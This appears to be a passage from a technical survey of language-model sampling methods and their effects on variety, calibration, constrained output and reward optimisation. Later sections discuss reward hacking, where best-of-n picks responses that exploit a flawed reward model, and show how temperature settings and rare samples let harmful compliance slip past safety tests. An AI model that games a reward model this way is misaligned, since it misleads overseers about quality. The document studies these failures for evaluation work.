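In practice, sampling works on tokens, and an aligned model leaves little to adjust at most steps. If one token has probability 0.99 and another has 0.01, top-p at 0.9 only makes a nearly certain choice certain. Raising T to 1.5 lowers the first probability only to 0.955. Yang and colleagues gave this as the reason sampling settings have little effect on aligned models, and tested it on science and mathematics questions. The table shows the percentage answered correctly.

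| Model | T = 0.6, top-p 0.9 | T = 1, no truncation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, base | 78.0 | 63.5 |
| Llama-3-70B, aligned | 78.5 | 75.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 54.0 | 37.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, aligned | 63.0 | 50.5 |

The larger pair fits the explanation well. But the smaller aligned model still lost a fifth of its accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary that aligned models typically change by less than 10%.

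Higher temperatures add variety, though mostly in wording. Wang and colleagues sampled Llama-3 and OLMo-2 models at a range of temperatures, plotted variety against quality, and computed coverage, the area under each curve. A larger area means better combinations of variety and quality. "Nudging" in the table is an earlier method in which a base model generates most of the text and an aligned model supplies occasional tokens.

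| Method | Coverage, variety of wording | Coverage, variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, varying temperature | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| Aligned model, varying temperature | 0.269 | 0.104 |
| Nudging | 0.276 | 0.247 |
| Switching between the two models | 0.445 | 0.360 |

When variety is measured by content, the aligned model's curve is hardly better than the base model's. Some of the aligned model's advantage in variety of wording is also spurious, because very high temperatures produced long, poor texts full of unusual word sequences. On school mathematics, raising the temperature lowered accuracy without adding much real variety.

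West and Potts tested whether low entropy alone explained the aligned models' preference for 7. For each 8-billion-parameter aligned model, they tried temperatures up to 3 and chose the lowest at which next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. All four models were still less uniform than the base model, because much of the added entropy went to tokens that were not valid answers.

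In the worst cases, no usable temperature exists. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. At T = 1, it answered A in all 200 calls. On some of their tasks, the top two logits differed by more than 14. Even a difference of 14 requires a temperature of 14 / ln(7/3) ≈ 16.5 to produce a 70 to 30 ratio, but the API allows at most 2.

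Lifting the temperature limit would not help. Suppose that 50,000 irrelevant tokens each have a logit 25 below A's. At T = 2, B would have a probability of 0.08%, and the irrelevant tokens would have 16% together. At T = 16.5, A and B would be in the right ratio, but their combined probability would be only about 0.01%. Someone who runs the model locally could first ban every token except A and B. This works for a two-option question but not for an open request, which has no list of permitted answers.

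### One temperature for confidence

Temperature works better for correcting a model's confidence. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives 80% probability are right 80% of the time. Preference training can make a model overconfident, but in 2022 Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that a single temperature largely restored calibration in an aligned model.

If training multiplied all logits by the same factor, that would explain why a single temperature is enough to restore calibration. Suppose the evidence on a two-option question justifies 80% confidence, which is a logit difference of 1.39. If training doubles all logit differences, this difference becomes 2.77 and confidence rises to 94%. Dividing the logits by T = 2 restores the original confidence on this and every other question. It doesn't change the model's first choice, so accuracy stays the same. The calculation includes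 only the listed options, so it isn't affected by the tail of unlikely tokens that spoils text at high temperatures.

Later measurements of logits show that a temperature fitted to one kind of question may fail on another. Across the tasks that Jang and colleagues set GPT-4o, the difference between the top two logits ranged from 3.75 to more than 16. Reaching a ratio of 70 to 30 would take a temperature of 4.4 for the smallest difference and 19 for the largest. No finite temperature can produce the even split of a fair coin, because dividing unequal logits by the same number leaves them unequal. These findings do not contradict the 2022 result, because the tasks asked the model to imitate a stated distribution, which is different from being right 80% of the time.

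### Switching models token by token

A base model has the missing variety, and an aligned model knows how to finish a sensible answer. Wang and colleagues combine the two by choosing one of them for each token. Their best rule works as follows:

1. Run both models on the text so far.
2. If the aligned model's most probable token is punctuation or formatting, draw the next token from the aligned model.
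3. Otherwise, draw from the base model if its highest token probability is below a threshold, and from the aligned model if it is not.

The program switches models only between words, so it never joins halves of two different words. After "You should visit", the base model might give its most likely destination a probability of only 0.08. This is below a threshold of 0.3, so the base model would generate the next word. If that word is "New" and the base model then gives "York" a probability of 0.7, the program switches to the aligned model. Raising the threshold makes the base model generate more of the text. A geometric mixture instead blends the two distributions with the same weight at every step.

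The base model contributed most at the beginning of a response, which fits the finding that alignment removes the most options there. Yang and colleagues saw the reverse effect when they let an aligned model insert single words into a base model's text wherever the base model was unsure. Most insertions came early, and the base model's branching factor then dropped, which suggests that a few stock words were enough to narrow its later choices.

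The large gain in coverage comes more from adding a second model than from the rule for switching between the two. On NoveltyBench, a test of varied responses, choosing between the models at random reached a coverage of 0.451, compared with 0.474 for the best rule. For variety of meaning, random switching scored 0.409, slightly above the 0.397 for the probability threshold without the punctuation rule. However, random switching produced fewer of the best combinations of variety and quality, and none on one measure of meaning. Switching between two aligned models reached a coverage of only 0.014.

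Four expert raters compared the best switching rule with the aligned model alone. On NoveltyBench, they found the switched responses more varied in 79% of comparisons and rated their quality 4.04 out of 5, compared with 2.83 for the aligned model. The quality gap overstates the method's advantage, because the raters were probably judging an aligned model whose output had already been degraded by a high temperature. The researchers had matched the two sides by automatic reward at about 5.9, well below the 7.62 that the aligned model earned at its default setting in the pilot test.

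The gains from switching look more modest on the Hivemind queries. With quality matched to min-p's, 15% of responses from switching had a similarity below 0.6, compared with 8% for min-p and 5% for top-p. Switching also needs access to both models' weights, and at high thresholds it tends to end responses too early.

### Asking for several answers at once

Users of closed models can change the prompt instead. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for, say, five responses with a probability for each. The idea is that an aligned model still gives its most typical output, but the most typical answer to a request for a distribution is a range of responses. The user can get less typical responses by asking only for those with a probability below 10%.

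On creative writing, verbalized sampling raised variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over asking for one response at a time. With Tulu 3 70B after DPO, direct requests kept 24% of the base model's variety in poems, while verbalized sampling kept 67%. This gain added to the effect of temperature. For both models tested between T = 0.4 and T = 1.4, verbalized sampling gave better combinations of variety and quality than direct requests. Larger models gained more, while smaller ones lost some quality under the more complicated instructions.

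Much of the benefit may come from requesting several responses, with or without probabilities. People rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One at a time | Five at once | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, a plain list gave nearly all of the gain, but for poems and stories the probabilities mattered more. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports less favorable results for verbalized sampling on simple questions with many valid answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, a plain request for all of them reached 92.8% coverage, compared with 77.6% for the original verbalized-sampling prompt. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%.

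A list also differs from a set of independent draws because each item depends on the ones already written. When West and Potts asked for ten random integers in one response, the aligned models' overall frequencies became much more even. But their lists most often contained no repeated number, while truly random lists most often contain three repeats. Avoiding repeats is useful for brainstorming but is an error in a simulation of random draws.

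Rewording a prompt can increase variety even without a list. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five phrasings, including one that cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery, and all five raised the variety of the responses' embeddings. Under the strongest phrasings, the most common idea fell from 48% of the classifiable responses to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that was not statistically significant.

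These results bear on a dispute over whether changes at generation time are enough to restore variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that they are not, but their own evidence is narrow. They stopped the Think models from writing out their reasoning, and variety stayed as low as before. Jiang and colleagues also want training to play a part, partly so that users need not configure anything, and they found that min-p at T = 2 still left most responses very similar. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that one sampling rule's failure proves little about other methods. Results from verbalized sampling partly support them, although the method still left poems with a third less variety than the base model's.

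### Matching the spread of human answers

Social scientists have started to use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. They describe a person to the model, ask how that person would answer, and repeat this for many invented people. The variety in the answers has to match a known human distribution, so more variety is not always better.

Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 Pew Research Center survey questions, each with five ordered options, on behalf of 100 personas defined by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The total variation distance from the real answers averaged 0.46. In a smaller test with 50 repeated calls, 57% of persona-question pairs produced the same answer every time. Real people who share six such traits still disagree, and this procedure loses that variety. Copying the traits of actual respondents did not eliminate the difference from the real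 answers.

When the same model was asked in a single call what percentage of the population would choose each option, the distance fell to 0.22. Information about the distribution had evidently survived alignment even though sampling did not reproduce it, but some of that information may have been memorized from published Pew results. For users who need one answer per persona, shuffling the options and rewording the question between calls reduced the original distance by 21%, to about 0.36.

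Further training can also restore variety. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compares persona prompts with OpinionGPT, a model fine-tuned to represent particular groups, on 193 survey questions for ten groups. Persona prompting gave only a single answer in 98 of the 1,930 group-question combinations, and OpinionGPT did so in 25. Zhang and colleagues found that in simulated conversations about giving to charity, GPT-4.1 with verbalized sampling matched the human distribution of donations about as well as a small model trained on such conversations.

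A researcher can draw as many answers as needed from a described distribution with an ordinary random number generator. But if the answers to each question are drawn separately, the simulated respondents' views on taxes will be unrelated to their views on health care, unlike in a real population, however accurate the percentages are.

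## Sampling toward a stated target distribution

A researcher who simulates survey answers can state in advance which distribution the responses should follow. So can a programmer who needs valid code, or a developer who wants higher rewards without training a new model. Their targets share one form:

g(y) = P(y) × φ(y) / Z

The target distribution gives each response y the probability P(y) × φ(y) / Z, where P(y) is the model's own probability for the whole response, φ(y) is a weight of zero or more, and Z is the sum of P(y) × φ(y) over all responses. Such a target is easy to write down but hard to sample from, because the model produces one token at a time, while φ usually depends on the finished response.

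### Constraints, rewards and required averages

With a hard constraint, φ is 1 for allowed responses and 0 for all others. For example, a program might accept only valid JSON, a standard format for structured data. The target is then the model's distribution restricted to valid JSON, and Z is the probability that a sample from the unconstrained model is valid.

When a reward r defines the target, φ(y) = exp(r(y)/β) and P is the prior model. The target is then the prior reweighted by φ, which is also the optimum of preference training. A sampler that reached this target would replace that training with extra computation during generation.

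Other requirements concern the responses as a group. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, give the example of a model that should always write about sports and mention a female character in half of its texts. No score for a single text can express "half". They therefore look for the distribution closest to the original model, in KL divergence, among all those with the required averages. For one trait, let f(y) be 1 if a response has it and 0 if not. The solution is

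g(y) = P(y) × exp(λ f(y)) / Z

with λ chosen so that the average of f equals the required value. This is the reward-weighted prior for a reward of λf(y) and β = 1, which maximizes average reward minus KL divergence. All distributions with the required average earn the same average reward, so the one that maximizes this difference must have the smallest divergence.

Suppose 10% of a model's responses have the trait and the user wants 50%. Responses with the trait have a total weight of 0.1 × e^λ, and those without it have a total weight of 0.9. These are equal when e^λ = 9, so λ = 2.20 and Z = 1.8. Each response with the trait becomes 9/1.8 = 5 times as probable, and each response without it becomes 0.56 times as probable. The KL divergence from the original model is 0.51 nats. Repeating one stock response that has the trait could also reach 50%, but if that response had a probability of 1%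 in the original model, the divergence would be 1.66 nats.

The user chooses a target average for f(y) and must find the λ that produces it. Khalifa and colleagues draw samples from the original model, weight each by exp(λ f(y)), and adjust λ until the weighted average of f(y) matches the target. Requiring every response to have the trait corresponds to an infinite λ. Anything correlated with the trait will shift too. For example, if responses with female characters tend to be longer, increasing their share also raises the average length.

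### The exact next-token rule

Any of these targets can in principle guide generation one token at a time. Let ψ(x) be the average of φ over all the ways the model might finish a partial response x:

ψ(x) = Σ P(c | x) × φ(xc)

The sum runs over all continuations c. The target's total probability for responses that begin with x is P(x) × ψ(x) / Z. Dividing this quantity for x plus a token v by the same quantity for x alone gives the rule:

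g(v | x) = p(v | x) × ψ(xv) / ψ(x)

Each token's probability is multiplied by ψ, the expected weight of the responses that begin with it. For a hard constraint, ψ is the chance that the model, sampled without reweighting from that point, will finish with a valid response. Over a whole response y, each ψ in a numerator cancels with the next denominator, so the response's probability is P(y) × φ(y) / Z. The power distribution is the special case φ(y) = P(y)^(α−1), and the rule then reduces to the earlier formula p(v)^α × ζ(v).

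Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, call ψ the optimal twist function and note that it satisfies a recursion:

ψ(x) = Σ p(v | x) × ψ(xv)

The recursion runs backward from finished responses, so computing ψ exactly would still require visiting every possible ending. Practical methods differ mainly in what they use instead of the exact ψ.

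### Why masking gives the wrong distribution

The usual way to enforce a format is constrained decoding, which sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero at each step and rescales the rest. Structured-output software and commercial services both offer it. Constrained decoding replaces ψ with 1 if any valid ending exists, however unlikely, and with 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model's first token is "a" with probability 0.6 or "b" with probability 0.4. After "a", the second and last token is "c" with probability 0.1 or "d" with probability 0.9. After "b", "c" and "d" each have probability 0.5. The only forbidden response is "ad".

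| Response | Model | Target | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ac | 0.06 | 0.130 | 0.60 |
| ad | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| bc | 0.20 | 0.435 | 0.20 |
| bd | 0.20 | 0.435 | 0.20 |

Masking changes nothing at the first step, because both a and b can still lead to a valid response. After a, masking forces the unlikely c, so "ac" gets ten times its original probability, although it is the least probable valid response under the model. The exact rule uses ψ(a) = 0.1 and ψ(b) = 1. The weights for the first token are 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for a and 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 for b, so a comes first only 13% of the time.

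The error can be far larger. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, consider strings of five binary digits that must be all zeros if they start with a zero. If the model treats all strings as equally likely, each of the 17 valid ones should have probability 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2. With twenty digits, the correct probability would be about 1 in 524,000, and masking would still give 1/2. For constraints that software can check token by token, *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends the result to speculative decoding, a technique for faster generation in which a small model drafts tokens and a larger one checks them.

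Masking can also fail to produce a valid response. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song et al., 2026) points out that a model writing JSON may keep opening brackets. The mask allows each bracket because a longer text could close them all, but the response is invalid if it reaches the length limit before they are closed.

### Cheap substitutes for lookahead

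The crudest substitute is a logit bias, a constant that the sampling rule adds to a token's logit at every step. It requires almost no extra computation. If a response has the trait exactly when it starts with a particular token, adding 2.20 to that token's logit at the first step raises the share of responses with the trait from 10% to 50%.

A trait that can appear anywhere in a response is harder to control. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.1% at each of 100 steps, so that it appears in about 10% of responses. A bias of 1.94 at every step raises that to 50%, but 15% of responses then contain the word at least twice, because the bias still applies after the word has appeared. In the distribution closest to the original in which 50% of responses contain the word, only 2.4% would contain it at least twice.

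A learned predictor estimates ψ from the partial response. FUDGE (2021) trains a classifier on unfinished texts to predict whether the finished text will have the desired trait. Other methods fit the expected reward by minimizing squared error. The predictor must score every candidate token at every step, so Zhao and colleagues design theirs to score the whole vocabulary at once.

For a fixed grammar, the predictor can be tiny. Özgü and colleagues drew 1,000 unconstrained responses per grammar from Mistral 7B and recorded whether each was valid. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict validity from the candidate token and information that masking software already tracks about its position in the grammar. Fitting took at most five minutes. Over 14 grammars for logical formulas, the average KL divergence from the target to the method's output was 0.16 nats with masking and 0.04 with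 the correction. The correction also reduced generation time from 3.0 to 2.5 seconds per response, probably because fewer responses had long, forced endings. It did worse than masking on two grammars and on one of four database queries. The divergence covers only valid responses that appeared in 1,000 plain samples, so it mostly excludes rare ones.

Expert and anti-expert models supply the lookahead in another form. One model learns from text with the trait and the other from text without it, and the sampling rule draws from

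p(v) × [E(v) / A(v)]^a

rescaled to sum to one. E and A are the two models' next-token probabilities, and a sets the strength. Suppose E and A match the original model's behavior with and without the trait perfectly. By Bayes' rule, E(v)/A(v) is then proportional to the odds that the response will have the trait after v, whereas the exact rule for requiring the trait uses the probability. For rare traits the two nearly agree. But if one token makes the trait 90% likely and another makes it 99% likely, the exact rule favors the second by a factor of 1.1, while the odds favor it by a factor of 11. With a = 1, the method therefore overshoots once the trait is already likely. It also runs two additional models at every step, though these can be small. GeDi, a related method, uses Bayes' rule to recover the probability itself. Dang and colleagues note that neither GeDi nor FUDGE guarantees that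 a response will satisfy a constraint.

### Rejection and importance sampling

Rejection sampling needs no lookahead. For a hard constraint, it draws plain responses until one is valid, which takes 1/Z attempts on average, where Z is the probability that a plain response is valid. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) relates the number of attempts to the KL divergence from the target to the model. This divergence is −ln Z, so the average number of attempts grows exponentially with it. If one plain response in a million is valid, the divergence is 13.8 nats and a valid response takes a million attempts on average.

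Rejection sampling can also meet the required average above. When 10% of draws have the trait, the sampler accepts all of them and one in nine of the rest. The accepted responses from each group then make up 10% of all draws, so half of the accepted responses have the trait. This takes an average of five draws per accepted response, and the resulting distribution is exact.

Lipkin and colleagues apply the same idea to single tokens. Their sampler draws a token and checks it. If the token is invalid, the sampler removes it and draws again. This gives the same distribution as masking, and so has the same bias, but it typically checks two or three tokens instead of a vocabulary of 100,000. On a task that required strings to match complicated patterns, it took 0.13 seconds per string, compared with 6.91 seconds for full masking.

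Importance sampling can remove the bias. It draws N complete responses from a distribution q that is easy to sample from, gives each the weight P(y) × φ(y) / q(y), and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. If q comes from masking, a valid response's weight is the product, over all steps, of the total probability of the tokens the mask allowed. In the two-step example, "ac" has weight 0.1 and the others have weight 1. "ac" comes out 60% of the time with one draw, 40% with two, and 16% with ten, which is close to the correct 13%. Long responses need far more draws. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) cites a theorem that the number of draws needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence from the target to q.

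### Sequential Monte Carlo

Importance sampling discovers only at the end that a response was a bad bet. Sequential Monte Carlo applies the weights along the way. It keeps N partial responses, called particles, and repeats three steps:

1. Extend each particle x by a token v drawn from a convenient distribution q.
2. Multiply its weight by [p(v | x) / q(v | x)] × [ψ̂(xv) / ψ̂(x)], where ψ̂ is an estimate of ψ.
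3. If the weights have become very unequal, draw N new particles from the old ones in proportion to weight, and make the weights equal again.

The third step copies promising particles and drops poor ones. In the example, if both first tokens come from the model and ψ̂ is exact, particles that start with a have a tenth of the weight of those that start with b, so most of the particles starting with a are dropped before the second token.

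At the last token, φ replaces ψ̂. The intermediate estimates cancel, so the method approaches the correct target as N grows even if ψ̂ is poor, as long as ψ̂ never rules out a valid response. A better estimate reduces the number of particles needed. Designers can write the estimate by hand. For example, *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) suggests favoring partial sentences that already contain words typical of a required construction. A learned estimate needs to be tested on how well it ranks particles for the same prompt, because resampling depends entirely on that ranking. In work on music and dance generators, *LatticeSMC* (2026) warns that a predictor can seem accurate because it distinguishes easy prompts from hard ones, even if it ranks the particles for any one prompt at random.

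The method can help considerably even without learned lookahead. Lipkin and colleagues tested it with Llama 3.1 8B models. The first task below is writing JSON documents that fit a specification, and the second is translating a described goal into a formal planning language.

| Method | JSON, correct (%) | Seconds | Planning goals, correct (%) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 68.3 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
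| Constraint at each token | 78.1 | 3.8 | 18.0 | 0.8 |
| Ten samples, invalid ones discarded | 84.5 | 6.2 | 20.5 | 4.6 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, five particles | 90.3 | 10.5 | 52.8 | 2.6 |

The planning result overstates how well the method would work for most users, because the checker ran a correct plan in a simulator, and few users have such a plan. On two other tasks, where the token-level check never allowed a token that led to a dead end, sequential Monte Carlo was no more accurate than the constraint alone. Loula and colleagues also found only modest gains from correcting the bias of masking. In their experiments with code, database queries, planning and molecules, larger gains usually came from computationally heavy checks, such as running a partial program, that masking cannot use.

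### An experiment with learned lookahead

Dang and colleagues added learned lookahead to sequential Monte Carlo and measured accuracy and time. The main task was function calling, in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to answer a request by naming one of several supplied functions and giving the correct arguments. They used 1,000 test examples and a limit of 128 tokens.

The method has two parts. The first compiles the required format into a finite automaton, a table of states and permitted transitions, and works backward from the token limit to find which states can still reach a valid ending in the tokens that remain. Masking tokens that lead to any other state guarantees a valid response. The second part estimates how likely the valid endings are. It trains a hidden Markov model, a much simpler text model, to approximate Llama. This model is simple enough to calculate exactly how probable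 each next token is under it, given that the finished text will be valid. The proposal distribution is a geometric mixture of that probability and Llama's own, and the particle weights correct for the difference between the proposal and the target distribution.

The table shows results for calls in JSON format. Dang and colleagues measured generation time on one Nvidia H100 processor in batches of 16 examples. Unconstrained generation took 1.69 milliseconds per token.

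| Proposal | Correct, 2 particles (%) | Correct, 16 particles (%) | Milliseconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary masking | 68.2 | 69.7 | 1.83 |
| Lookahead, 1,024 hidden states | 68.6 | 71.5 | 5.26 |
| Lookahead, 16,384 hidden states | 69.2 | 71.6 | 17.30 |

Generating two million samples from Llama to train the lookahead took about two processor-hours, and fitting the simple model took another 0.2 to 3 hours. With 16 particles, ordinary masking still produced invalid calls 4.6% of the time, while both lookahead versions always followed the format.

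Lookahead reached higher accuracy with the same number of particles, but it did not clearly save time. If time grows in proportion to the number of particles, 16 particles with ordinary masking take 16 × 1.83 = 29 milliseconds per position and score 69.7%, while two particles with the larger lookahead model take 35 milliseconds and score 69.2%. The smaller lookahead model seems the better choice, since at 16 particles it scored within 0.1 points of the larger one in less than a third of the time. A score near 70% on 1,000 examples has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so lookahead's 1.8-point lead over masking is suggestive, although testing both on the same examples makes the comparison more precise.

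Results on 500 database queries suggest that the exact length-aware mask does most of the work:

| Proposal | 1 particle | 4 particles | 8 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary masking | 59.8 | 65.4 | 67.2 |
| Length-aware mask | 59.0 | 66.8 | 69.0 |
| Mask plus learned lookahead | 56.2 | 67.9 | 69.1 |

With eight particles, the mask contributed 1.8 points and the learned part added another 0.1. On function calling, the length-aware mask took 1.86 milliseconds per token, only slightly more than ordinary masking. Accuracy was lower with a single particle because there is nothing to resample, so errors in the simple model go uncorrected.

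### Best-of-n

The simplest way to use a reward at generation time is best-of-n, which draws n responses from the prior and returns the one with the highest reward. It needs no lookahead and works with any model that a user can sample from, but it requires generating and scoring n full responses.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give its exact distribution, assuming no two responses have equal rewards. Let F(y) be the probability that a plain sample earns at most r(y), and F⁻(y) the probability that it earns less. Best-of-n returns y with probability

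F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

which is the chance that all n rewards are at most r(y), minus the chance that all are lower. For the curt, neutral and warm replies, with prior probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2, best-of-4 gives 0.13, 0.53 and 0.34. The average reward rises from 0.50 to 1.21, and the KL divergence from the prior is 0.52 nats. The reward-weighted prior with the same divergence would average 1.26, so best-of-4 comes close to the best possible trade.

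Many papers calculate the divergence as ln n − (n−1)/n, which is 0.64 nats at n = 4. This formula assumes that each possible response has a negligible probability. A single response's rank, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, is then uniformly distributed, and the highest of n ranks, u, has density n u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density gives the formula. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence. With two equally likely responses, the true divergence cannot exceed ln 2 = 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000. The formula is accurate when the n draws are unlikely to include duplicates, so it may overstate the divergence for an aligned model that gives most of its probability to a few responses.

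Best-of-n beats a fresh plain sample with probability at most n/(n+1), or 80% at n = 4, because each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best. Further gains are slow, and each additional nat of divergence takes about 2.7 times as many samples.

### When the reward is a flawed proxy

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that no reward model gives better best-of-n results than one that ranks every response correctly. Real reward models make mistakes, and a larger n gives best-of-n more chances to select a response that the reward model has scored too high.

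Suppose 1% of responses are worthless but exploit a flaw in the reward model that earns them the top score. The other responses have true quality spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the reward model ranks them correctly. Best-of-n sampling avoids the worthless responses with probability 0.99^n. When it does, the selected response has an average quality of n/(n+1).

| n | Chance of an exploit | Average true quality |
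|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.82 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.80 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.36 |

In best-of-N sampling, the reward model's score keeps rising as the number of samples, n, grows. Experiments show that output quality rises and then falls, according to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which 25% of the preference labels were wrong, about the rate at which human raters disagree, and quality fell once n exceeded 16. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases in which best-of-N falls short of a better policy by an amount that grows at least in proportion to √n times the reward model's error.

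Averaging several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Another remedy is soft best-of-n, which picks among the n candidates with probability proportional to exp(r/β). This is importance sampling with the prior as q, so as n grows it approaches the reward-weighted prior instead of the single highest-scoring response. If an exploit's reward is 1 higher than a sound response's, its probability relative to that response then rises by a factor of at most e^(1/β). *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of candidates at random and comes close to the reward-weighted prior with only one parameter to tune.

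*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested the soft version on models that control robots. In one condition with a flawed predictor of the robot's motion, robots safely completed 43.8% of tasks without steering, 48.7% with ordinary best-of-n and 53.0% with soft selection. The best selection strength differed eightfold between conditions, so users would have to tune it. Very soft selection lost most of the benefit.

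### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor proposed the q-quantilizer, a rule that sets an explicit limit on how much harm a bad score can do. It sorts the possible actions by score, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution's probability, and draws at random from what remains. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, describes the result as a compromise between imitating a human and maximizing a goal.

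Applied to responses, this is truncation by score with a retained mass of q. Rescaling multiplies the probability of each surviving response by 1/q, and no response gains more. If c(y) is any cost of zero or more that the score overlooks, then

Σ Q(y) c(y) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(y) c(y)

where Q is the quantilizer's distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most ten times the base distribution's, even if nobody knows what the cost is. Taylor also proves that quantilization is optimal among strategies with this kind of guarantee.

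Best-of-n has a similar guarantee. Its exact formula implies that no response becomes more than n times as probable as it was under the prior, so its expected cost is at most n times the prior's. In the example with exploits, best-of-10 picks an exploit 9.6% of the time and a 0.1-quantilizer does so 10% of the time. The quantilizer's responses have a higher average true quality, 0.86, because they never come from outside the top tenth. But the quantilizer takes more computation. An approximate version might draw 100 responses and choose at random among the ten with the highest scores.

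The strength of the guarantee depends on the base distribution. If one in 20 responses from the base distribution is disastrous, a bound of ten times that rate still permits a disaster half of the time. Quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games, according to MIRI. If a system quantilizes each of ten decisions separately with q = 0.1, the probability of a particular series of decisions can rise by a factor of 10^10.

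Nucleus sampling has the same weakness over the tokens of a response. With p = 0.9, it raises no token's probability by more than a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, at any one step. Over L tokens, the limit is (1/0.9)^L, which is about 38,000 for 100 tokens and 8 × 10^22 for 500. The actual increase is smaller wherever the kept tokens hold more than 90% of the probability. Even a tight limit would apply to responses that no one had scored, because nucleus sampling ranks tokens by probability.

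## When sampling settings differ from those used in training or testing

The result of a safety test depends on both the model and its sampling settings. Suppose that, after a harmful request, a model assigns probability 0.97 to a token that starts a refusal and 0.03 to one that starts a compliant answer. With greedy decoding, the model always refuses. It complies 3% of the time with plain sampling, about 0.1% of the time with sampling at T = 0.5, and never with top-p sampling at p = 0.95. A developer who tests the model with one of these settings and releases it with another doesn't know the compliance rate that users will get. Some providers now fix the settings, but anyone who runs an open model can choose them.

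### How consistent refusals are

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests from two public collections. Each model responded to every request 20 times without sampling truncation, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start a random number generator). Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled all 70,080 responses as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got more than one label.

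The next table holds temperature fixed. It gives the percentage of requests for which the five seeds did not all produce the same label.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

These percentages depend on the number of responses as well as on the model. If a model refuses a request 95% of the time, the chance of at least one other label is 23% in five responses and 64% in twenty. Some of the variation comes from the judge. Greedy decoding can vary slightly between runs, but Qwen 2.5 produced five identical greedy responses for 154 requests, and the judge still gave mixed labels to nine of them. Many of the label changes are between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance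 as refusal, the average share of requests with mixed labels across all 20 responses fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

Higher temperature made individual results less predictable without making the models more compliant overall. Full compliance was least common at T = 1 (3.0%), possibly because some of those responses were too incoherent to be useful. In a separate analysis of Llama with a different judge, responses were inconsistent mainly on requests where the rules are unclear. Fewer than 16 of the 20 responses to a request shared a label for 89% of the 112 copyright requests, but for none of the 15 self-harm requests.

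Benchmark designers need to know how far they can trust a single response. With Llama, one response matched the most common label among five for 98.7% of requests at T = 0 and 90.3% at T = 1. Using three responses raised the T = 1 figure to 94.8%. These figures somewhat overstate reliability, because the responses being checked are among the five that determine the most common label.

### One in a million

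A response with probability one in a million has a 0.1% chance of appearing in a test of a thousand samples. In a million samples, it appears once on average and has a 63% chance of appearing at least once. In a billion, it appears about a thousand times. A test that finds no harmful responses therefore proves little about rare ones. If none of a thousand samples is harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, since at that rate 5% of such tests would find no harmful responses.

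*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on 313 plainly worded harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests that received at least one harmful response.

| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 samples at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
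| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
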